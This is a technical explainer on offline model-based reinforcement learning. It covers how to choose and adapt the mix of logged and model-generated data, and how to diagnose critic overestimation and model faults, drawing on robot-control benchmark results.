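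On most tasks, including Walker2d, COMBO's implementation adds to this by computing the first average in the term on states from the mixed batch. Logged states make up 80% of those states at f = 0.8 and 50% at f = 0.5, so the two runs are scored on different states.

The result may also be fragile. When Jackson and colleagues reimplemented COMBO, it scored 84.5 on walker2d-medium, close to the original result, but only 3.1 on hopper-medium. Different settings or dataset versions could explain the drop. If so, that is a reason to repeat any selection on one's own data and code.

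### Scores from held-out data

Model error on held-out transitions can't be used to rank ratios. The dynamics model finishes training before f has any effect, so every candidate ratio shares the same model and the same error. A large error is only a reason to include higher ratios among the candidates.

The dynamics model predicts different returns for the candidate policies, but ranking them by predicted return would favor those that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, because the policies were trained on its rollouts. Scoring them with a second model, trained on other data, would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

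Choosing by the critic's own values or losses has also worked poorly. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing by the training objective on the full dataset failed on D4RL because of value overestimation. It also cites an earlier robot-arm project that chose settings by the loss on a 20% validation set and got policies that did badly in the simulator.

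Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy, the behaviour policy, collected. One common estimator, weighted importance sampling, averages the logged returns but gives more weight to episodes whose actions are more likely under the new policy than under the behaviour policy. An episode's weight is the product of these probability ratios over its steps, so if the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each action in a 50-step episode, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate. The method also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are often unknown.

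Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a new critic on held-out transitions while the policy stays fixed. It suits continuous actions, such as motor forces. But its targets include values for the new policy's actions, so it has to extrapolate when the log lacks those actions. Policies trained mostly on rollouts are the most likely to take such actions, so its estimates for them are the least reliable.

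#### Repeating the split

A held-out score also depends on which episodes end up in the held-out set. If only a few episodes in the log went well, a random split may leave almost none of them for training or almost none for evaluation. Nie and colleagues prove that in some problems, relying on a single split therefore carries a substantial chance of choosing a poor setting, while averaging the scores over many splits identifies the best one.

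Their procedure splits the episodes at random into two halves, trains every candidate on one half and scores it on the other. It repeats this with new random splits, averages each candidate's scores and retrains the best candidate on all the data. They compared it with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and holds out each in turn. The table shows the true performance of the selected policies, given as success rates in the robot-arm rows and as returns in the others.

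| Task | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, moving a can | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Robot arms, transport | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,304.5 | 1,296.9 | 1,304.5 | 1,392.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 2,530.0 | 3,481.3 | 3,657.8 | 3,657.8 |
| Sepsis with hidden information, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
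| Sepsis with full information, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |

Five random splits matched or beat the other methods in every row. Cross-validation probably suffered because each held-out set contained only a fifth of the data. On the 1,000-patient task, selection with a single split chose good and bad policies almost equally often from the 540 candidates. More splits don't make up for too few episodes, though. With 200 patients, even the best procedure chose a policy much worse than the best candidate.

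These candidates were combinations of algorithm and settings, and some performed far better than others. Two runs that differ only in f may be much closer in performance, so a score precise enough for rejecting a bad algorithm may be too noisy to distinguish f = 0.5 from f = 0.8.

Splitting the log can also lead to the wrong ratio, because each candidate trains on half the data and the best f can depend on the amount. By the single-pair formula, if the model's bias did not shrink with more data, a best ratio of 0.5 on half the log would become 0.67 on the full log.

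### A worked selection

Suppose a company has 1,000 episodes of a robot arm packing boxes, each 200 steps long, or 200,000 transitions in total. The episodes came from three versions of a hand-written controller, so they cover more behavior than a single policy would produce but include little deliberate exploration. The company wants to use COMBO but cannot test policies on the real arm.

At f = 1, the plan uses CQL, the model-free method that COMBO becomes when all its states and transitions come from the log. Comparing the other candidates with this one shows whether the rollouts help.

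| Step | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Splits | Five random half-and-half splits, by episode | Evidence from Nie and colleagues |
| Ratios | 0.05, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 | Evidence for leaving out 0; judgement for the exact values |
| Conservatism | β = 0.5 and β = 5 at every ratio | Evidence that β can change scores by tens of points |
| Seeds | A new seed for each split | Judgement |
| Baseline | Behaviour cloning on each split | Evidence from Jackson and colleagues |
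| Choosing β at each ratio | Lower average conservatism term | Evidence from nine datasets, all simulated robots |
| Choosing f | Highest average fitted Q-evaluation score | Evidence for policies in general; judgement for f |
| Ties | Candidates within two standard errors of the leader | Judgement |
| Final training | Retrain the chosen setting on all the data | Evidence from Nie and colleagues |

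The plan uses the conservatism term only to compare values of β at the same ratio, which avoids comparing the term across ratios. The plan includes two values of β because a single poor value could make every ratio fail. On walker2d-medium, COMBO scored 1.9 with β = 0.5 and 81.9 with β = 5, a difference of 80 points, compared with 11 points between its two ratios.

Suppose fitted Q-evaluation gives these invented results, averaged over the five splits. The standard errors come from the differences between each candidate and the leader on the same split.

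| Candidate | Estimated return | Gap to the leader | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.05 | 66.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| f = 0.5 | 71.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| f = 0.8 | 73.0 | – | – |
| f = 1 | 65.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 60.0 | 13.0 | 1.7 |

A ratio of 0.8 performs best, and both 0.5 and 0.05 are within two standard errors of it. The ratio of 0.05 counts as tied only because its results vary so much between splits. The company breaks the tie by choosing the ratio closest to 0.5, in this case f = 0.5 itself, because an even split limits the damage when nobody knows how biased the model is. If f = 1 had also been tied, the company would have chosen it instead, because the rollouts would have added model error without showing a clear benefit. If behaviour cloning had been tied, it would have been sensible to keep the existing controller.

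The two-standard-error threshold is rough. Any two random halves of the log share about half their episodes, so the five results are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. The standard errors also leave out any bias that fitted Q-evaluation has on every split. Before accepting the result, the company should check how often the chosen policy's actions differ sharply from the logged ones in similar states. If they often differ sharply, the estimated return is mostly extrapolation.

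Retraining on the full log leaves no unused data for estimating the final policy's return. A company that needs such an estimate has to set some episodes aside before the first split.

The selection needs 30 COMBO runs, 10 CQL runs and 5 behaviour-cloning runs, plus 3 COMBO runs at the end in case one seed fails. With the timings that Jackson and colleagues report for a million updates, these runs take about 14 hours on one modern GPU. The 25 evaluations would add about 2 hours, assuming 5 minutes each. Training a dynamics model for each split and for the full log would take additional time. The original COMBO experiments took a day per run on an older GPU, and at that speed the 33 COMBO runs alone would take 33 days.

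## Changing the ratio during training, or weighting transitions one by one

With a fixed ratio, every update uses the same mix of real and synthetic data, and every synthetic transition has the same weight. But conditions change during training. Online, real data accumulates and the model improves. Even with a fixed log, the policy keeps moving away from the behaviour policy. Some methods therefore adjust f during training, while others keep f fixed and discard or discount synthetic transitions that look unreliable. Most of the evidence comes from online training, so offline users need to check whether each result depends on anything they don't have.

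### A schedule learned by a second learner

Lai and colleagues turned their theoretical argument for a rising ratio into AutoMBPO, which treats the choice of MBPO's settings as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. A second learner, the controller, adjusts the settings while MBPO trains. One episode for the controller is a whole MBPO training run, which goes as follows:

1. Every 125 real steps (500 on one task), the controller receives the number of real transitions so far, the model's loss on validation data, the critic's loss, the policy's recent change, its average return in the real environment and the current settings.
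2. It multiplies f by 1.2, divides it by 1.2 or leaves it alone. It also decides whether to retrain the model, and it can change the rollout length and the number of policy updates per real step by one.
3. MBPO continues with the new settings.
4. After every 1,000 real steps, an evaluation in the real environment measures the policy's average return, which is the controller's reward.
5. At the end of the run, a standard policy-training algorithm called PPO updates the controller, crediting it only with the improvement over MBPO's original settings.

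The ratio starts at 0.05. The controller could raise it above 0.5 within 1,625 real steps by making thirteen increases in a row.

The six tasks were Hopper, Ant and Humanoid in one physics simulator, and versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in another. AutoMBPO beat MBPO's original settings on all six over ten seeds, with p-values below 0.03. The controller raised f during training on every task. Lai and colleagues then let the trained controller schedule one setting at a time, with the others fixed at MBPO's values. Scheduling f alone kept much of the gain on almost all tasks. Scheduling the number of policy updates helped on Hopper but failed on Ant, while scheduling model retraining helped on Ant but failed on Hopper.

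This is good evidence that MBPO's 5% is a poor constant, but weaker evidence that the ratio has to rise. The comparisons include f = 0.05 and the model-free SAC, equivalent to f = 1, but no constant in between. If a constant f = 0.3 were much better than 0.05, almost any rising schedule would look good. In another of the paper's tests, starting the controller at 0.5 made little difference to final performance, so the low start does not seem to matter much. A run with f fixed at 0.5 would have been the most useful control.

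The controller also needs a lot of training, which took 100 or 200 MBPO runs per task. Lai and colleagues measure this in computing time, which on Hopper was about 91 hours, or as long as five to six complete MBPO runs. The number of real steps used is much harder to justify.

| Task | MBPO runs to train the controller | Real steps per run | Total real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100 | 50,000 | 5 million |
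| Ant | 100 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Humanoid | 200 | 100,000 | 20 million |

On Ant, that is more than the 3 million steps that SAC, which uses no model, needed to match MBPO. Using that many steps makes sense only if the controller can be reused. Some evidence suggests it can. In six transfers between the tasks in the second simulator, a controller trained on one task did slightly worse on another than the controller trained on that task, but still clearly beat MBPO's original settings.

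If a controller were trained in a simulator and then transferred to a setting with only a log, most of its inputs would be useless. The average return would be unavailable, the number of real transitions would be fixed, and the model's validation loss would stay constant because offline methods fit the model once. When Lai and colleagues removed the transition count and validation loss from the controller's inputs, its performance dropped, even though the return was still available.

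### Two uncertainty rules that point in opposite directions

An option that takes less computation is to tie the ratio to a quantity that training already produces. *Uncertainty-driven Imagination for Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kalweit and Boedecker, 2017) trained a dynamics model alongside DDPG, a model-free algorithm, and used synthetic data only when uncertainty was high. According to Lai and colleagues, this rule uses the critic's uncertainty and leads to many synthetic transitions early in training and only real ones near convergence. On three simulated robot tasks, the method learned at least 40% faster than DDPG with multiple updates per step. That baseline used no synthetic data, so the speedup reflects the combined effect of the rollouts and the rule.

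Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, do the opposite with a real robot arm: they hold synthetic data back until the policy is confident. Their method takes a recorded stretch of the robot's movement, perturbs the actions slightly and has a video model predict what the cameras would have shown. A separate reward model labels the outcome as a success or a failure. The weight on this synthetic data in the critic's loss is

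maximum weight / (1 + c · Hᵖ).

H is the policy's entropy on real states, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. The parameters c and p set how sharply the weight falls as H rises. In practice, Xue and colleagues use a linear version of the rule and cap the synthetic share at 0.30, so f never drops below 0.70. They also balance generated successes against generated failures to stop the synthetic data from pushing the critic's values up or down overall.

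Across five manipulation tasks, WorldSample averaged a success rate of 82% after about 23,000 training steps. The same kind of learner without synthetic data reached 56% after 56,000 steps. WMPO, which improves the policy mainly on rollouts from the same video model, reached 69%. Mixing real and synthetic data therefore beat using only real data or mainly synthetic data, though WMPO differs from WorldSample in more than the ratio. To test whether the schedule mattered, Xue and colleagues removed parts of WorldSample and compared the results on one task, which was to insert a block into a hole.

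| Version | Success rate | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 10,000 |
| No entropy schedule | 61% | 18,000 |
| No balancing of successes and failures | 76% | 12,000 |
| Neither | 86% | 32,000 |
| No synthetic data | 63% | 40,000 |

Oddly, removing both parts gave a higher success rate than removing either one alone. The version with neither part trained for longer, and noise could also contribute, since the results don't include the spread over repeated runs. The full method clearly learned fastest, but it is hard to say how much of that speed comes from the schedule, especially without a version that used a constant synthetic share of, say, 15%.

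The two approaches conflict if taken as general rules. An agent early in training usually has an uncertain critic and an undecided policy, so one rule would give it more synthetic data and the other less. Neither rule measures the model's error, which should determine the ratio. In the single-mean formula, the best f rises with n · b², the number of real samples times the model's squared bias. As training proceeds, n rises and b² falls, so f should rise if n changes faster, as it did under Kalweit and Boedecker's rule, and fall if b² changes faster, as in WorldSample.

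WorldSample's video model improves very quickly. Its predictions scored 10.3 decibels on a standard measure of image quality when it had adapted only to human demonstrations, and 29.7 after the robot's own experience was added. The scale is logarithmic, so the squared pixel error fell about 87-fold. Pixel error is only a rough guide to bias in the critic's targets, but such poor early predictions are a good reason to wait before relying on the model's rollouts. A model that predicts joint angles in a simulator probably becomes useful much sooner, in which case the early shortage of real data matters more.

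In offline training, n and the model are both fixed, so neither argument applies directly. But the model's bias on new rollouts probably grows as the policy drifts away from the log, which is a reason to raise f over time or to select rollouts more strictly.

### Choosing the mix by optimisation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to optimise the mix directly in *ROAD*. They study offline-to-online learning, where an agent first trains on a log and then continues in the real environment. Both data sources are real, so f is always 1, and the method instead adjusts m, the share of each batch that comes from the old log. ROAD can show how to pick a mix, but not how to handle model error.

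A critic can fit its targets well and still produce a poor policy, so Yang and colleagues treat the choice of m as a two-level problem. The inner level trains the critic to minimise its usual loss on a batch with a given m, and the outer level searches for the m whose critic leads to the policy with the highest return. Computing the exact gradient would require unstable estimates of how often the policy visits each state and action, so they use a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among fixed options and learns which ones work best.

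At the start of each period, such as an episode, the bandit picks the m from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with the highest value of

(average recent score of m) + √( 2 · log(k) / number of recent periods that used m ).

Here k is the number of periods so far, up to a limit of 1,000 on most tasks. The second term is large for options that the bandit has rarely tried lately, so it keeps returning to them. The score is

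Δ_log − Δ_new.

Δ_log is the critic's average value for the current policy's actions at logged states, minus its average value for the actions in the log. It should rise as the policy improves on the behaviour policy. Δ_new is the same difference on newly collected data, and subtracting it discourages mixes that make the critic overestimate.

The paper reports results for fixed and adaptive ratios on 24 tasks, with four seeds each. The row below for the best constant per task is the average, across tasks, of the highest result among six fixed ratios.

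| How m is set | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random in each period | 58.45 |
| Falling steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 | 59.00 |
| Favouring logged transitions close to the current policy | 61.80 |
| Best single constant for all tasks (0.1) | 62.15 |
| Best constant for each task | 66.40 |
| ROAD | 71.95 |

ROAD scored 9.8 points higher than the best single constant. Choosing a constant for each task would recover a little over 4 of those points. The remaining 5.5 or so are real evidence for adapting the ratio, because picking the best of six noisy averages after the fact overstates how well the constants perform. ROAD beat the task's best constant on 23 of the 24 tasks, but eight tasks, including all five with the hopper robot, account for 85% of the total gain. On the other 16, the average margin is 1.3 points. The hand-made schedule did worse than a constant m of 0.1, so varying the mix over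 time did not help unless the variation responded to something useful.

Using the same score to choose between logged data and model rollouts would be risky. A model that overrates the policy's actions would raise the critic's values for them, and therefore Δ_log. The bandit could then favour the ratio that allowed the most overestimation. COMBO's selection rule uses a similar difference in critic values but prefers the run where it is lower. The danger is visible in Yang and colleagues' tests, even though these used only real data. When they used Δ_log alone as the score, the result on hopper-medium-replay fell from 99.1 to 52.8, while the drop on two halfcheetah datasets was below 3 points.

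### Selecting transitions and the effective ratio

All these methods move one number for the whole batch. Model error varies from place to place, so another group of methods judges synthetic transitions individually, usually by how much the models in the ensemble disagree. There are several things to do with a doubtful transition:

- A filter discards it. M2AC, an online method, ranks synthetic transitions by uncertainty and filters them by rank.
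- Truncation discards it along with the rest of its rollout, as Frauenknecht and colleagues do.
- Reweighting keeps it but reduces its influence on training. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) gives imagined transitions different discounted weights according to the model's uncertainty about them.
- Correction changes its content, for example by shifting the predicted outcome according to the model's known errors on similar logged transitions.

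Each of these changes how much real data counts, even if nobody touches f. The effective ratio is the share of the total weight in the critic's loss that rests on real data after selection. If synthetic transitions have an average weight of w̄, counting discarded ones as 0, and nothing replaces the discarded ones, then

effective f = f / (f + (1 − f) · w̄).

Suppose a batch at f = 0.5 has 100 real and 100 synthetic transitions. Of the synthetic ones, 60 involve familiar state-action pairs that also appear in the log, and 40 involve unfamiliar pairs that don't. The table compares these treatments:

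- The filter removes 30 of the 40 unfamiliar transitions. The algorithm may then refill the batch to 100 synthetic transitions with others that pass, or leave it smaller.
- Truncation removes all 40 unfamiliar transitions and 10 familiar ones that came later in the same rollouts, and the algorithm refills the batch.
- Reweighting gives familiar transitions a weight of 0.8 and unfamiliar ones 0.2.
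- Correction moves each familiar prediction halfway towards the logged average and can do nothing for unfamiliar ones.

| Treatment | Real share of the weight, whole batch | Real share, familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 | 20% |
| Filter, refilled | 0.50 | 0.54 | 7% |
| Filter, not refilled | 0.59 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Truncation, refilled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
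| Reweighting | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5% |
| Correction | 0.65 | 0.81 | 20% |

The refilled filter is the most misleading case because the batch is still exactly half real. An unfiltered batch would need f = 0.82 to contain as few unfamiliar pairs. The filter has the opposite effect on familiar pairs. Its replacements are mostly familiar, so real data gets only as much weight there as in an unfiltered batch at f = 0.41. No single value of f could produce both effects, which is the reason to select transitions. Two papers can therefore both report f = 0.5 and train on very different mixtures.

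Reweighting can also produce a schedule without anyone designing one. If the policy reaches unfamiliar states during offline training and the average weight on model transitions falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the effective ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.83 at a nominal 0.5. Unlike AutoMBPO's schedule, this one needs no real evaluations, but it does need an uncertainty estimate that follows the model's true error, and ensemble disagreement often follows it poorly. A filter that always keeps the same fraction of transitions would not adapt as the model gets worse. In Frauenknecht and colleagues' tests on the Humanoid task, replacing their uncertainty threshold with M2AC's ranking rule substantially reduced performance.

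Frauenknecht and colleagues expected a loose threshold to destabilise training, because the policy could exploit the model's errors, but found that a very strict one did too. They suspect that the critic overfitted to the narrow range of synthetic data that remained. Their policy trains only on the rollout buffer, so a strict threshold can't shift weight to real data. Instead, they scale the number of policy updates with how full the buffer is, so that a quarter-full buffer gets a quarter of the maximum number. Fixing the number at 20 moderately reduced performance.

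### Are the gains worth the extra settings?

The case for adaptive methods depends heavily on which constant they beat.

| Method | Main settings it adds | Compared with a well-chosen constant? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMBPO | Starting values, step size, decision interval, the controller's own training settings | No, only with 0.05 and model-free training |
| WorldSample | Maximum share, shape of the entropy rule, balance of successes and failures | No |
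| ROAD | List of candidate ratios, window length, exploration strength, weight on Δ_new | Yes, but all its data is real |
| Uncertainty threshold | One scaling factor to tune, two others fixed for all tasks | No |

ROAD's scores were fairly insensitive to its added settings. Varying its window and exploration strength on the halfcheetah robot changed the average score by less than 3 points. The weight on Δ_new mattered more on hopper-medium-replay, where raising it from 1 to 2 lowered the score from 99.1 to 85.0, although a weight of 5 gave 93.9.

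At least some offline evidence supports selection, since filtered rollouts beat every fixed rollout length in the 100-episode experiments. But those experiments did not hold the share of real data constant, so some of the difference could come from a change in the ratio.

Extra settings are a bigger problem offline because candidates have to be compared using noisy scores. Four constant ratios give four candidates, while letting f start and end at any of those four values gives 16. If all the candidates were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the winner's score would be too high by about 2.1 points on average with four candidates and 3.5 points with 16. A schedule would therefore need a fairly large true advantage to stand out.

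With a fixed log, a constant f is the sensible default, and a filter or a set of weights is a better first addition than a schedule. Users can check a filter's uncertainty estimate on held-out transitions, at least for logged actions, but can judge a schedule only by the policy it produces. A fair test of the filter in the example above would compare it with unfiltered runs at f = 0.41 and f = 0.82 as well as at 0.5. If the filter beats only the run at 0.5, the improvement may come entirely from correcting a badly chosen ratio.

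## Recognising and repairing a bad mix

A policy trained on a mix of logged and synthetic data can fail for reasons unrelated to the real-data ratio. Changing f may reduce the effect of such a fault but does not fix it. The metrics recorded during training can often narrow down the cause before anyone starts a sweep.

| What the training run shows | Likely causes | Test that separates them | First setting to change |
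|---|---|---|---|
| Critic values above any possible return | Inflated rewards from the model, or targets that rely on untrained values | Compare rollout rewards with logged rewards | Rollout length or number of critics |
| Critic values far too low, and no learning | Poor reward predictions, or too much pessimism | Compare predicted and true rewards on held-out transitions | Training of the dynamics model |
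| High return in the model, poor real return | Model errors that the policy exploits, or a poorly trained policy | Run the policy in a second model | Uncertainty penalty or filter |
| Actions almost identical to the logged ones | Too much pessimism, or data that is hard to beat | Weaken the penalty at the same f | Penalty or conservatism coefficient |
| Good fit to D, poor fit to held-out data | Too many updates on few transitions | Reduce the updates at the same f | Number of updates |

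### Critic values above any possible return

If rewards are at most r_max, no policy can earn a discounted return above r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. The limit is somewhat higher for SAC, which adds a bonus for random actions. Critic values above the limit are wrong even if the critic's loss is low.

The same formula helps find the cause. A critic value of Q requires an average reward of about Q · (1 − γ) per step. If the rewards in the rollouts are that high, the dynamics model is inflating them. If they are much lower, the error comes from bootstrapping.

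*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports both the critic's values and the rollout rewards on D4RL, using the standard procedure without an uncertainty penalty. The critic's values rose above 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step. But on Walker2d's medium-expert data, rewards in the rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics.

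The explosion in the critic's values starts at the last state of each rollout. Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, each action moves a robot by at most 1, and rollouts last one step. Some rollouts end at position 11. The critic's value for 11 then enters the target for moving right from 10, but no transition in either buffer starts at 11, so no update corrects that value directly. If the critic's estimate for 11 is 1,000, moving right from 10 seems to be worth about 990, and the policy learns to move right from 10.

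Sims and colleagues call these states edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach them at the last step of a rollout but none can reach them sooner. Longer rollouts move the edge outwards without removing it. With five-step rollouts, the critic trains on positions up to 14 but not on those between 14 and 15.

An error in the critic's values can keep growing because the values share parameters. Suppose raising the critic's value at the start of a rollout by 1 also raises its untrained value at the end by g. Each time an error passes from the end of a k-step rollout to the start and back to the end, it is multiplied by about g · γᵏ, so it grows without limit if g is above 1/γᵏ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that threshold is 1.01 for one step, 1.05 for five steps and 1.90 for 64 steps.

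None of this requires model error, so a perfect model should fail too. Sims and colleagues tested this by running MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, with the true simulator in place of the learned model. They used nine D4RL datasets, with six seeds each. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty becomes zero and the result also applies to MOPO and similar methods. The table gives average scores over each robot's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. RAVL is the method the paper proposes.

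| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Swapping in a perfect model also removed the penalty, so the result suggests that the penalty had been controlling the critic as well as protecting the policy from model error. MOPO's penalty tends to be higher where critics disagree, but the correlations on three datasets were only 0.27 to 0.49. Performance fell only slightly on Halfcheetah, so the problem is not equally severe in every environment.

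Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a toy two-dimensional world with known dynamics, using ten-step rollouts for a task that lasts 30 steps. The critic's values exploded and the rewards had no effect on the policy. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states, solved the problem.

Correct values are not available in practice, so RAVL trains ten critics (30 on one dataset) and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. The critics disagree most at states where they have not trained, so this mainly lowers the values of those states. Sims and colleagues retuned one RAVL setting for the perfect model, which may have helped RAVL slightly, but the gap on Walker2d is almost 90 points.

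No ratio removes this problem entirely, because the log contains no transitions from edge-of-reach states either. At f = 1 there are no rollouts, so the critic gets no training on the policy's unlogged actions, which is the cause of the overestimation in MAD-TD. Critic values can therefore explode at either end of the range, for different reasons.

### Long rollouts in NEUBAY

Another remedy is to make rollouts much longer. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a method with no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 dynamics models and uses one of them for each entire rollout. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can adapt to the model it is in, and later to the real environment.

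A rollout ends when the models' predictions differ from each other more than they do anywhere in the log. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

In an H-step rollout, the value of the first action is the discounted sum of H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's value at the end. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in the critic's value adds 99 to the estimate at H = 1, 95 at H = 5, 53 at H = 64 and 0.6 at H = 512. Longer rollouts rely less on the critic and more on predicted rewards, which reduces overestimation if the model stays accurate.

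To test this, Ni and colleagues ended rollouts at a lower level of disagreement. The table shows average scores on D4RL's running robots and on NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots but narrower data.

| Rollout ends when disagreement exceeds | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The highest level in the log | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9% of levels in the log | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
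| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

At the 90% threshold, scores were 5 or lower on 16 datasets, and the critic greatly overestimated the policies' performance. The other settings had been tuned for the longest rollouts, which may exaggerate the decline, but the explanation does predict a collapse with inflated critic values.

NEUBAY achieved the best average score to date on seven of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of those seven. Its D4RL average of 80.1 was close to the 83.6 of the best conservative method, but it scored only 28.8 on mazes where another model-based method scored 64.9. It did best on poor-quality data and on data with moderate coverage. It was among the best methods on only three of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

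Even with long rollouts, NEUBAY still needed pessimism in some cases. Adding a penalty raised its score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8. Across D4RL, however, a small penalty barely changed the average score, and a large one reduced it to 57.4.

NEUBAY still uses f to weight real and synthetic data in its loss. Ni and colleagues tuned f between 0.05 and 0.95 for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They found that 0.05 often worked poorly and recommend values from 0.5 to 0.95. In their view, a high f limits reliance on the model without an explicit penalty. Their summary of sensitivity tests leaves out f, so it doesn't show how much a wrong choice reduces performance on average.

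These results seem to contradict the advice to keep rollouts short, which Janner and colleagues' Hopper experiments supported. But Janner and colleagues set the length in advance, while NEUBAY stops each rollout when its models disagree too much.

NEUBAY's models also use layer normalisation, which limits the size of a network's internal signals. Without it, predicted states on halfcheetah diverged after about ten steps. Reducing the number of models from 100 to five lowered the D4RL average to 65.9.

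With a standard ensemble and a fixed cut-off, short rollouts are still the safer choice, as long as a penalty or several critics control the values at the edge. Stronger penalties may make longer rollouts safer. Ni and colleagues cite tests of ADM-v2, a method that can roll out whole episodes. In those tests, long rollouts helped most under strong penalties and could hurt under light ones.

### Critic values that are far too low

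*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC, the model-free algorithm it builds on, in online training. MBPO used f = 0.05 and one-step rollouts. It learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, whose robots also appear in D4RL. But on several of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, it never did better than a random policy, even though the suite has similar robots to Gym's and uses the same physics engine.

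The ratio seemed to be the cause, because final returns on two of the failing tasks fell as the synthetic share rose, and even a small share did severe damage on humanoid-stand. Based on these results alone, one would have set f = 1 and stopped using the model. The researchers also tried 174 combinations of model settings in 441 runs, and none worked consistently.

A perfect one-step model let MBPO learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC. Edge-of-reach states could be part of the reason, because 95% of the targets relied on the last state of a one-step rollout, though neither paper tested this.

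A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to the way MBPO trains its dynamics model. They saved the data from a successful SAC agent and gradually fed it to MBPO's model, so a failing policy could not spoil the data. This revealed two faults on humanoid-stand:

- **Scale of the targets.** One network predicts both the state and the reward, and MBPO does not put them on a common scale. The reward had too little influence on the loss, so the model predicted rewards near zero when the true ones were much higher. Synthetic data made up 95% of each batch, so the critic's values were far too low as well.
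- **Prediction of changes.** MBPO's model predicts the change in the state, not the next state itself. On this task, that led to a high predicted variance and unreliable synthetic transitions.

The repair was to normalise each target separately and predict the next state directly. The table compares MBPO with SAC on the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, using six seeds each.

| Tasks | Original MBPO | With both fixes |
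|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: stand, walk, run | Near random | Better than SAC |
| Quadruped: walk, run | Near random | Better than SAC |
| Hopper: stand, hop | Near random | Still worse than SAC |

Normalisation alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left performance close to random. The two fixes together also preserved MBPO's strong results on the six Gym tasks. The ratio stayed at 0.05 throughout, and repairing the model made this seemingly unworkable setting work on five of the seven tasks.

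The hopper tasks have touch sensors whose readings change abruptly on contact, and a Gaussian prediction represents these changes poorly. With those readings removed, the repaired method matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop.

Two methods that filter uncertain transitions, M2AC and the one by Frauenknecht and colleagues, also failed on humanoid-stand until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the methods' models. A filter based on disagreement between models probably misses this fault because all the models can predict the same wrong reward.

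Predicting changes works for NEUBAY on other tasks, with layer normalisation. The general check is to compare predictions with held-out data, separately for the reward and each state variable. The average error over all outputs can be low even when the reward prediction is useless.

### High return in the model but not in reality

Before deployment, it can help to compare the critic's value for the starting states with the discounted return that the policy earns in long model rollouts. If the critic's value is much higher, the critic is probably wrong. If the two agree but are far above any return in the log, the policy may be exploiting errors in the model. A high prediction can also be correct, since COMBO far outperformed the best logged episode on the jumping task.

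Another check is to run the policy in a second model trained on different episodes. If the return falls sharply there, the policy probably depended on errors in the first model. A return that stays high doesn't rule this out, because the two models may share a mistake.

If a few real episodes are available, the model's prediction error on them shows whether the policy has reached unfamiliar states. Chen and colleagues found much higher errors on the offline agents' test episodes than on the online agent's. In the maze, however, the offline agents set off in a poor direction even where the model was accurate, and reached unfamiliar states only later. Checking the error at each step can therefore show whether the policy was making bad choices before it left familiar states.

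The first remedy to try is a stronger uncertainty penalty or a stricter filter. Raising f helps only if the log contains the actions the model gets wrong.

### A policy that copies the data

If a policy's actions and estimated return are nearly the same as those of behaviour cloning, the rollouts are adding little. The most likely cause is too much pessimism. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot-machine arms. The log covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time, and their models disagree roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first. With a large enough penalty, the policy always picks the first arm, even when the second pays more. Changing f would not correct this, or any other case where an action is missing from the log.

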